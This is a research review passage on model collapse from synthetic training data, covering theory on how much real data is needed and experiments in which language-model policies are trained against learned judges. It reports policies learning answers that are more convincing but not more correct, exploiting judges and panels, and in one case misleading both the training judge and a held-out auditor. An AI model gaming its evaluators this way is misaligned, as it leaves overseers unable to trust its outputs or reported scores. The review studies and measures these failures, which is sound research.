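*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small neural network that filters synthetic data by giving each sample a weight between 0 and 1. The network learns from samples that people or another program have labelled good or bad, and it also learns to pull the model's estimate towards the one that the good samples give. Its accuracy therefore depends on the labelled set.

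Han and colleagues state that the error then vanishes even if every round uses the same number of samples. But in their proof they assume that the random error added each round shrinks to zero, which normally requires increasing the number of samples. If that number stayed constant, a filter that halved the old error in the repeated-mean example would hold the variance at about 1.33 units, which would prevent collapse but always leave some error.

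Even a perfect verifier of correctness can't restore variety, because it can't accept an unusual but valid proof that the model has stopped producing. Alemohammad and colleagues found the same risk in experments with images, where selecting typical-looking samples for quality made diversity fall faster. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) instead studies correction, in which a person or a program with expert knowledge changes the synthetic samples before the next model trains on them. Correction could in principle restore something the model no longer generates, if the corrector knows it is missing.

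Filtering by content can also miss traits that aren't visible in any single sample. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes experiments in which a model with a preference for owls generated data that had nothing to do with owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the preference, even after the researchers had filtered the data for proper formatting. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, as is usual when a model trains on its own output.

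The review recommends monitoring for drops in the variety of word sequences and in performance on rare cases, which tends to decline early. Neither drop would show up in a verifier's acceptance rate, because a model that repeats a few correct answers can pass every check.

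## How much fresh data theory asks for

In theorems about training on synthetic data, the required share of real data ranges from anything above zero to almost all of the training data. The range is this wide because "enough" can mean enough to keep the error from growing without limit, enough to make the long-run error as low as possible, or enough that a larger dataset still produces a better model.

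### The best weight for equal batches

The repeated-mean example shows how to find the mixture with the lowest long-run error. In each round, the loop collects n fresh real samples and draws n samples from the latest model. It sets the new estimate to w times the real average plus (1 − w) times the synthetic average, then discards both batches. As before, one unit of error is the variance of a single real batch's average.

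If the latest model has an error variance of V, the synthetic average has an error variance of V + 1. It inherits V from the model, and drawing a finite sample adds 1. The errors in the two averages are independent, so:

next V = w² + (1 − w)² · (V + 1)

In the long run V stops changing, which gives:

V = (w² + (1 − w)²) / (1 − (1 − w)²)

| Real weight w | Long-run error variance V |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.3 |
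| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.618 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 1 (real data only) | 1 |

Synthetic data help only if w is above 1/3. Below that, the developer would do better to ignore them.

The best w follows from the standard rule for combining two independent estimates, which weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. The real average then gets a weight of (V + 1)/(V + 2), which is also the variance of the combined estimate. In the long run, w and V are therefore equal, and w = (w + 1)/(w + 2). This simplifies to w² + w = 1, so w is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He and colleagues proved this result and showed that, for large samples, the same weight is best in a family of models that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression.

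The gain is modest, since about 1.6 batches of real data would give the same error variance of 0.618 without any synthetic data. A developer who can keep old real samples reaches 0.5 after two batches, and the error keeps falling after that. The golden ratio is therefore the best weight only for a loop that has to discard its real data, for example because a privacy law limits how long a company may store it.

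### When synthetic samples outnumber real ones

With μ real samples per synthetic one, He and colleagues' formula for the best weight is:

w = (√(μ² + 4μ) − μ) / 2

The long-run error variance again equals this weight. The table compares it with simple pooling, in which every sample counts equally and w = β.

| Ratio μ | Weight under pooling | Error under pooling | Best weight | Error at best weight | Synthetic data help only if w is above |
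|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.50 | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.52 | 27% | 0.27 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 62% | 0.62 | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.92 | 92% | 0.92 | 83% |

A large synthetic batch reproduces the previous model's estimate almost exactly, so it retains information from the real batches that the loop has discarded. When synthetic samples dominate, pooling them with the new real batch gives the real batch too little weight.

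The table also shows that the error variance at a given real weight depends on the batch sizes. A real weight of w = 0.05 gives an error variance of 9.3 when the batches are equal, but 0.51 when the weight is 0.05 because there are 19 synthetic samples for every real one.

### Regression with more coefficients than samples

Neural networks often have more adjustable parameters than training examples. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* analyses this case for linear models. In each round, every input gets a fresh real label and a synthetic label from the previous model. Many coefficient vectors fit the mixed labels exactly, and the minimum-norm method picks the shortest.

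This method's error is the sum of a variance and a bias. The variance comes from noise in the labels and depends on w through the same formula as V above. The bias comes from having too few samples to determine all the coefficients, and neither w nor the number of rounds changes it. The best weight is therefore still 0.618, but it reduces the error by a smaller percentage. With twice as many coefficients as samples, uncorrelated input features, and noise as strong as the signal, the error is V + 0.5. It falls from 1.5 with real labels alone to 1.12 at the best weight, a reduction of 25%, compared with 38% for the mean.

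Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients, which shrinks the model's predictions towards zero. In a loop, the synthetic labels are predictions that the penalty has already shrunk, and the next fit shrinks them again. The long-run bias is the same as with a penalty 1/w times as large, so w = 0.5 doubles the effective penalty. The best w lies between 0.5 and 1. It approaches 0.618 when the penalty is very light and 1 when it is very heavy, and it can be close to 0.5 when the labels are noisy. The paper proves this for three kinds of data: uncorrelated features, signals spread randomly over many features, and features with one dominant direction of variation.

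The lower limit of one half applies when real and synthetic labels are equally numerous, and it does not mean that half of all training data must be real. For the mean, at least, the best weight for real data is much lower when synthetic samples dominate. The paper also considers a loop that collects fresh labels for only some inputs and pools all the data. For some ratios of coefficients to samples, that loop cannot avoid collapse.

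### How much keeps the error bounded

When estimating the mean, any positive weight w on the real data keeps the long-run error finite. Estimating the variance of a bell curve is harder because the errors multiply from round to round. He and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the estimated variance grows without limit if w is below about 1/m, where m is the number of synthetic samples per round. With 100 synthetic samples per round, the real data need a weight of at least about 1%.

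Marchi and colleagues look for a similar threshold in their growing pool of human and synthetic samples. The model chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, as a language model does when it picks the next token, and in the long run its probabilities follow this equation:

rate of change of θ = (τ(θ) − θ) + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here θ is the model's list of probabilities, θ₀ is the human distribution, and τ(θ) is the distribution the model samples from after temperature has sharpened or flattened θ. The first bracket pulls the model towards its own samples, and the second pulls it towards the human data. The last term, ε, is training error.

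Earlier work measured the distance between two distributions by squaring the difference in probability for each outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This is misleading when there are many outcomes. If one distribution is spread evenly over half of 10,000 outcomes and another over the other half, their distance is only 0.02, even though they don't overlap. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to π/2 for distributions that don't overlap, however many outcomes there are.

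Their theorem guarantees that the loop approaches a neighbourhood of its resting point. With the most favourable choice of a free constant, the condition simplifies to:

μ > (η + 2/(T · r)) / h

T is the temperature, η is the largest training error for any outcome, h is the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data, and r is the lowest probability at the resting point.

The theorem's threshold is sufficient but not necessary, as a fair coin shows. At temperature 1 with no training error, h and r are both 0.5, so the threshold is μ above 8, or a real share above 89%. But at temperature 1 the model samples from exactly the distribution it has learned, so τ(θ) = θ and the first bracket is zero. Only the pull towards the human data is left, and the model converges to a fair coin for any positive μ.

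Lower temperatures do create a threshold. Near the fair point, sampling at temperature T multiplies any small imbalance by 1/T, so the coin stays fair only if μ is above 1/T − 1. Equivalently, the real share β must be above 1 − T.

| Temperature | μ needed to keep the coin fair | μ required by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | above 8 |
| 0.8 | above 0.25 | above 10 |
| 0.5 | above 1 | above 16 |

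At temperature 0.5 and μ = 0.5, for instance, the loop settles at about 79% for one side of the coin.

The theorem requires so much fresh data because its proof bounds the effect of the model's own samples separately, as if that effect were always as harmful as possible. The proof doesn't use the fact that another term largely cancels this effect.

The theorem's threshold rises steeply when some outcomes are rare. At temperature 1 with no training error, the condition becomes μ > 2/h², where μ is the number of human samples per synthetic one and h is the probability of the rarest outcome. That means more than 200 human samples per synthetic one if the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%, and more than 20,000 if it has a probability of 1%. The Fisher-Rao distance depends on relative changes, so a shift of 0.001 hardly matters for an outcome with a probability of 0.5 but can eliminate one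 with a probability of 0.001. The proof has to cover the worst relative change for every outcome.

Most of that increase is an artifact of the proof, but rare outcomes do need a larger share of real data. The theorem also requires μ to be above η/h, and this requirement is realistic. If training error lowers an outcome's probability by η each round, then at temperature 1 the probability settles at h − η/μ. With η = 0.001, a word that makes up 1% of human text survives if μ is above 0.1. A word that makes up 0.1% survives only if μ is above 1, meaning more than half the data is real.

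### How fast a growing pool recovers

A small share of real data can also be enough to reach the right answer eventually but too little to reach it soon. Suppose a pool keeps all its data and grows by equal batches, and that a share β of each batch is real while the rest reproduces the current model. Round t removes a fraction β/(t + 1) of the remaining error, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−β). Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds at β = 50% and 1,024 times as many at β = 10%.

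*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) proves a general version. Suppose a learner's error would fall as n^(−q) with n real samples and no synthetic ones, where q is often about 0.5. If a share β of each round's data is fresh and real, the error after t rounds falls at least as fast as the slower of t^(−q) and t^(−β), apart from a logarithmic factor when q and β are equal. Any positive share of fresh real data makes the loop converge to the true distribution, but a share below q slows learning. If the real data come from a biased source, the loop converges to the biased distribution instead.

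Their simulations with simple distributions broadly matched these rates. They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% fresh real text per round, variety held up and the model's predictions on held-out text kept improving. Unlike in the theorem, each round trained the existing model on new data only, instead of fitting a new model to the whole pool. The theorem's assumptions also don't directly cover likelihood-based training, the usual method for language models.

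A 10% share of fresh data is not always enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) mixes fresh real samples with samples from the current diffusion model, a type of generator widely used for images. In its example, the generated distribution gradually dispersed when 10% of the data were fresh and remained stable when 90% were. If each round trains only on its own mixture, there is no older real data to limit the damage from a bad round.

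### Strong model collapse

The most pessimistic theorem concerns whether more data still improves the model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. Both kinds have the same distribution of inputs, but the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule. The total amount of data grows while the real share β and the difference between the rules stay fixed. With n examples, d coefficients and label noise of variance σ², the error on real data is approximately:

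error = σ²d/n + (1 − β)² · c²

Here c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' labels for the same input. More data shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged, so the error levels off. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse. With σ² = 1, c² = 1 and 100 coefficients, the formula gives:

| Synthetic share | Lowest possible error | Examples at which σ²d/n has fallen to that level |
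|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

Dohmatob and colleagues say that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause the effect, and Ott cites the result but gives the figure as 0.1%. Any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops the gains, so neither figure is a threshold. With a tiny share, the gains stop only when the dataset is very large and the error is already very low.

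Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. With synthetic labels in the mix, improvement slowed and then stopped, and the effect faded only as the synthetic share approached zero. They also trained GPT-2 models on a mix of simple original stories and stories that an earlier model had generated from the same prompts. The synthetic stories slowed improvement. The researchers expected it to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show that.

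Reweighting doesn't remove the problem, because any fixed weight on the synthetic data leaves an error proportional to the square of that weight. The best weight on synthetic data therefore falls to zero as the dataset grows. In a test with 10,000 real examples and 100 coefficients, the formula correctly predicted that discarding the synthetic data was best.

Changing the order of training does help, according to *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026), which analyses stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks. The same error remains however much data there is if real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, but it disappears if all the synthetic examples come first, even with the same synthetic share. The synthetic data then affect only the starting point for training on real data, and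 enough real training erases the influence of that starting point.

Li and Zou also derive an exact condition for such a head start to be useful. With a single coefficient, synthetic training helps if:

(average error after synthetic training)² + variance after synthetic training < (original error)²

Suppose synthetic training leaves the coefficient 0.5 too high on average, with a variance of 0.25. The left side is then 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. Training helps a model that started 2 away from the true value, because 0.5 is less than 2² = 4, but it hurts one that started 0.6 away, because 0.5 is more than 0.6² = 0.36. Synthetic training is therefore more likely to help a poor initial model than a good one.

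Evidence from large language models also suggests that the type of synthetic data matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of large-scale training. Mixtures with generated textbook-style text led to notably higher loss in other domains, especially with small amounts of data. But the benefits outweighed the harm when the type of synthetic text and the mixing ratio were suitable.

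### Why the theorems do not contradict one another

The theorems make different assumptions about where the synthetic data come from and what the loop does with old data:

| Result | Source of the synthetic data | How the data grow | Real data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Previous model | Larger batches; old data discarded | Any fixed share lets the error fall towards zero; w = 0.618 is best for equal batches |
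| Wang and colleagues | Previous model | More rounds; old data kept | Any fixed share, but small shares are slow |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed source with the wrong rule | One larger mixed dataset | A share that approaches 100% |
| Li and Zou, real data last | A fixed source with the wrong rule | One larger dataset in two stages | Any fixed share |

If half of a dataset is real and the other half comes from a fixed synthetic source with c² = 1, the error never falls below 0.25. If the synthetic half comes from the loop's previous model instead, larger batches improve that model too, so ten times as many samples per round cuts the long-run error to a tenth.

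Dohmatob and colleagues also derive this second case, in which each newly trained model generates the next round's synthetic labels. This multiplies the initial mismatch by (1 − β)² every round. The long-run error is then σ²d/n divided by 1 − (1 − β)², where n counts real and synthetic examples together. When half the examples are real, this is 0.67 times the error from the real half alone, the same ratio as in the repeated-mean example.

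In their experiment, however, the iterated mixture did worse than the real half alone. This may be because every round used the same real examples, which also makes synthetic data harmful in the repeated-mean example. It may also be because the experiment ran for only five rounds, which leaves about 0.1% of the initial mismatch, enough to dominate the error once the dataset is large.

Which theorem applies to a policy trained in a simulator probably depends on whether the simulator is retrained. A frozen simulator is a fixed source, so more rollouts don't correct its mistakes. A simulator retrained on fresh transitions in every round is closer to a source that improves as the loop runs.

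### What happens when a policy selects the data

None of these theorems covers a policy optimised against a learned simulator or judge. They assume that synthetic samples are typical of the model that produced them, except that Marchi and colleagues' equation includes a temperature setting. Wang and colleagues list data curation, reinforcement learning from human feedback and learned reward models among the processes their theory leaves out.

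In the repeated-mean example, suppose selection shifts the average of every synthetic batch by b, because the loop keeps samples that look better than they are. The shift builds up from round to round, like the systematic fault described earlier. In the long run the estimate is off by b · (1 − w)/w, which is 19b at w = 0.05, b at w = 0.5 and 0.62b at w = 0.618.

If b equals the standard error of one real batch, the squared shift at the golden-ratio weight, w = 0.618, is 0.38 units. Adding the variance of 0.62 gives a total of 1, the same as the error from real data alone, so the synthetic data no longer help at that weight. Raising w to about 0.78 reduces the total to 0.77. Larger batches make the shift larger relative to the random error, because they reduce only the random error. With 100 times as many samples, the same b is ten standard errors, and the total at w = 0.618 is about 39 times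 the error from real data alone.

In an actual loop, b would not stay constant either. As in the earlier example of equally good plans, choosing from more options makes the winner more overestimated. The amount of real data needed to offset selection would therefore depend on how extensively the policy searches, which none of these theorems include as a variable.

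## Errors that the policy and its judge share

Several experiments with language models have measured what happens when a learned judge decides which outputs a policy trains on.

Suppose a policy answers a hard problem ten times and gets it right once. The judge accepts the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones, and training then favours all four. If the policy learned to give only answers like these four, it would be right 25% of the time instead of 10%. But the judge would then accept everything the policy wrote, so further rounds would not teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a problem the policy never solves, every accepted answer is wrong, so training can only teach the policy which errors the judge accepts.

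### How much optimisation a reward model can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as a policy is optimised against a judge. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human ground truth, and its verdicts trained smaller reward models to act as judges. In one set of experiments, the policy wrote n answers and the judge picked the best. The true score of the chosen answers followed this curve:

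true score = d · (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original policy's. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how fast exploitation cancels that gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score and reduced exploitation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons between pairs of answers did little better than chance.

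Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no true reward and risks exploitation. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%.

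The proof assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset, which looks too pessimistic because neural networks generalise to new answers. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences. In both papers, the comparisons come from a fixed starting policy. Neither paper tests labels on answers that the policy comes to favour later, although a loop that retrains its judge would collect such labels.

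### Higher acceptance with the same accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a loop in which one language model was both policy and judge. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the policy answered each of 128 training problems four times. The judge scored the answers without a reference solution, and training made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones for the same problem. A held-out audit compared final answers with the known correct ones.

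Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the policy's reasoning mode and requiring a short, structured answer. Across the 1,319 test problems, self-play raised the judge's acceptance rate for the 4-billion-parameter model from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a longer test of five rounds, acceptance remained near 90% and accuracy did not clearly improve.

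A control run used the same data and training method but rewarded answers that exactly matched the known solution. In that run, the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to score the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% with the 8-billion-parameter one. The policy gave about as many wrong answers after training as before, but they were more convincing.

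When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs. It did not rise in the other two, so a developer who ran the loop only once could easily have concluded that it was safe.

### The judge–truth gap and its ceiling

The judge–truth gap follows from three rates. Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the fraction of correct answers that the judge accepts (its true-positive rate) and f the fraction of wrong answers it accepts (its false-positive rate). Then:

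acceptance rate = a · t + (1 − a) · f

judge–truth gap = acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) · f − a · (1 − t)

The first term of the gap counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. In Zhou's main experiment, the policy's accuracy (a) stayed at about 0.2 and the share of correct answers accepted (t) at about 0.96, so almost all the change in the gap came from the share of wrong answers accepted (f). Before training, the judge already accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers, which produced a gap of 51 points. Training widened the gap to 73.5 points.

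An acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. Zhou describes this ceiling as falsifiable, but it is a matter of arithmetic if a is the current accuracy. What the experiments can show is how close a loop comes to it:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
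| 8-billion-parameter model, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

The gap was small when the policy was accurate because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the policy gave full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. About 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with nearly 80% when the policy gave short answers. On the factual questions, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

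Difficulty alone did not determine the size of the gap either. On problems from the two hardest levels of a standard competition mathematics benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model was 64% accurate with full reasoning, and the gap before any self-play was only 8.6 points. A loop that keeps moving to problems its policy mostly fails would stay in the range where the gap is dangerously large, however capable the policy became.

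The ceiling calculated from starting accuracy holds only if accuracy does not fall. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small policy that started at 33% accuracy on GSM8K, which gives a ceiling of 67 points. After 150 training steps against a frozen judge with 1 billion parameters, the policy solved 2% of the held-out problems and the judge accepted nearly all its answers, a gap of about 98 points.

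### Why a second judge often accepts the same errors

An obvious remedy is to ask a different model. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | False-positive rate before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
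| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |
| The same panel if its errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

These figures come from the run with the mildest result. Across three runs, the unanimous panel passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers after self-play.

The last row is the product of the three judges' separate false-positive rates, which is the rate the panel would have if their errors were independent. Before self-play, the panel's actual rate was 44%, nearly double the 24% expected from independent judges. After self-play, even independent judges would have passed 47% of wrong answers. The panel therefore failed both because its members tended to accept the same wrong answers and because the policy had learned errors that each member accepted more often.

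When the panel's unanimous verdict was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge outside the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Errors transfer better to some judges than to others. Wang took wrong answers that had passed Qwen2.5 judges and gave them to a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters. On Wang's scale, 0 is a judge's starting false-positive rate and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. Answers optimised against the weakest Qwen2.5 judge scored at most 0.05, so they hardly transferred. Those optimised against two stronger ones scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The same calculation on Zhou's figures gives 0.17 for the Llama judge and 0.65 for Gemma. A second judge from a different company may therefore add a lot of protection or very little.

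Judges also share errors when nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli scored their answers on 1,000 pairs against the majority view of 100 people on each pair, and deliberately included pairs on which people disagree. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

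### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed why adding judges brings so little. Suppose each judge's score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus two errors: c, which is the same for every judge, and u, which is different for each one and unrelated to the others. With J equally noisy judges:

error variance of the average score = variance of c + (variance of u) / J

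average disagreement between judges = (variance of u) · (J − 1) / J

Adding judges shrinks only the second part of the variance. In the earlier example of 100 equally good plans, the highest estimate was about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The table below shows the effect of adding judges on selection by repeating that calculation for 100 equally good answers and judges whose errors each have a variance of 1. In the last two columns, 40% of that variance is shared, close to the average correlation of 0.39 between Kohli's judges.

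| Judges | Error variance, independent | Overestimate of the winner | Error variance, 40% shared | Overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.6 |

A panel of J judges is worth J divided by 1 + (J − 1) times their correlation in independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation can't raise that above 2.6. In a training loop, this formula overestimates the panel's worth because it assumes that the correlation stays constant as training moves the policy toward answers that all the judges overrate.

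The disagreement formula contains only u, so disagreement between judges doesn't measure the error they share. Suppose five judges all score an answer 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, in which case the judges have made no error, or 0.4, in which case they share an error of 0.5. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. An ensemble of simulators has the same weakness when every member makes the same wrong prediction.

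Measuring shared error requires an outside estimate of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A single noisy anchor is misleading because its mistakes look like an error common to all the judges. If the anchor underrates an answer by 0.2, every judge appears to overrate it by 0.2. Afrin and Shihab therefore measure each judge's error against two anchors and calculate how the two sets of errors vary together, which cancels the anchors' own noise.

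This works only if each anchor is right on average and its errors are unrelated to those of the other anchor and the judges. Two similar language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. An exact answer check paired with a judge from an unrelated model family is more likely to meet them. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned anchors from different families, the anchors' rankings correlated at 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the anchors must therefore be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, where no exact check exists.

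They also tested panels of up to five judges on 120 GSM8K problems, with 32 answers per problem from a weak model. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of five other ways of using the scores, including methods that account for correlation, clearly beat a plain average. In Kohli's experiments, better aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap between the results and what independent judges would have achieved.

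### Judges that answer first

When Zhou instructed the judge to work out the problem itself before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. Requiring the judge to write down its own final answer first, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, reduced this rate to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. This comparison used 128 problems, so 1.2% is roughly one wrong answer. On the full test set, a version in which the judge never saw the policy's answer also accepted about 1% of wrong answers, and it accepted 97% of correct ones.

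An ordinary judge can accept any wrong answer that looks plausible. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy when it solves the problems itself)

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it could share a wrong answer with the policy on at most 7% of them. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions to a word problem usually end in different numbers. Yes-or-no questions lack this protection because they have only one wrong answer, so a judge and a policy that are both wrong always agree.

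The rate of 71.9% was ten times the limit for an independent judge, so the instruction to work out the problem had not made the judge independent of the answer it was shown. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) checked 24 default judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Nine contained an instruction of this kind, and none required the judge to commit to an answer first.

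Zhou also used the answer-first verdict as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not rise much. The setting also favoured the judge, because the policy was the same model but had to answer with its reasoning suppressed. The policy got about 20% right, while the judge could solve 93%. If the policy were working at its full ability, a judge built from the same model would tend to fail on the same problems.

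In Zhou's tests on programming problems, a judge picked the best of 16 programs, and hidden tests checked whether its choice worked. Having the judge write its own program first reduced the judge–truth gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a weaker judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

Gozel found the same dependence with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in 12 rounds of eight, and each round built on the two with the highest scores. Half the score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests, in two runs per task:

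| Task | Ordinary judge | Answer-first judge | Judge's own success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 of 3 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 of 3 |

On the second task, the judge settled on a program that accepted badly formed input. In one run, the policy converged on the same mistake, and its programs ended with an official score of 0.99 but a hidden-test score of 0.667, exactly the same as the judge's program.

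The perfect result on the first task may be partly luck. The judge uses one program per run, and it solved this task in only one of three separate attempts. If its first attempt had been wrong, it could have failed as it did on the second task. Skill at the particular task mattered more than the model's general strength. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and when it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

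Gozel therefore recommends having the judge solve a few tasks and checking its answers against ground truth before using it. This cost about 15 pence for the larger judge. It also needs little real data, since a few checked solutions can show that a judge is unfit before training begins. But the tasks must have answers that can be matched or tested, and nobody has yet shown how a judge could commit to an answer for an essay or a piece of advice.

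### Frozen judges that resist longer

More accurate judges are harder to exploit, at least in small experiments. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight frozen judges in 12 pairings. The better a judge initially ranked correct answers above wrong ones, the less the policy exploited it (rank correlation −0.69). After 100 to 150 training steps, the best judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accepted about half of the wrong answers. The others accepted 76% to 99%.

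Across model families, a judge's size poorly predicted how often it would accept wrong answers. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. A larger lead over the policy did not reliably protect a judge either. In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was exploited 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to fully separate the effect of a judge's accuracy from the effect of its lead.

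Even the best judge produced no clear improvement in the policy. None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage. Using the same training recipe but rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge can't be the only reason the smaller policy made no clear progress.

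A frozen judge can also help at first and later do harm. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy trained on competition-style mathematics against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Without ground truth, a developer could not have told when to stop. Removing the judge's reasoning, which weakened it further, sped up the exploitation.

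Kenton and colleagues slowed it by training the policy to also act as a critic, which earns reward when the judge rejects a solution. Accuracy held for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. The critic also needed a limit on the length of its critiques. Without one, it soon won almost every case by exploiting the judge.

The evidence is less clear for judges that reason at length before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard for general instruction-following. Policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning, and using larger judges only delayed this. When the judges had learned to reason from the gold-standard model, the policies kept scoring higher with that model. But the researchers read the outputs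 of one such policy and found that it had learned a strategy that misled both the training judge and the gold-standard model. The policy also scored highly on a public benchmark that used a third model as its judge.

The audit in that experiment, the gold-standard model, was itself learned, so it was not ground truth in the sense used here. The policy never trained against it directly, but trained against judges that had learned from it, which may have led the policy to errors that the judges and the gold-standard model shared. An audit kept out of the training loop can therefore still miss the policy's errors if its own errors resemble the judge's.

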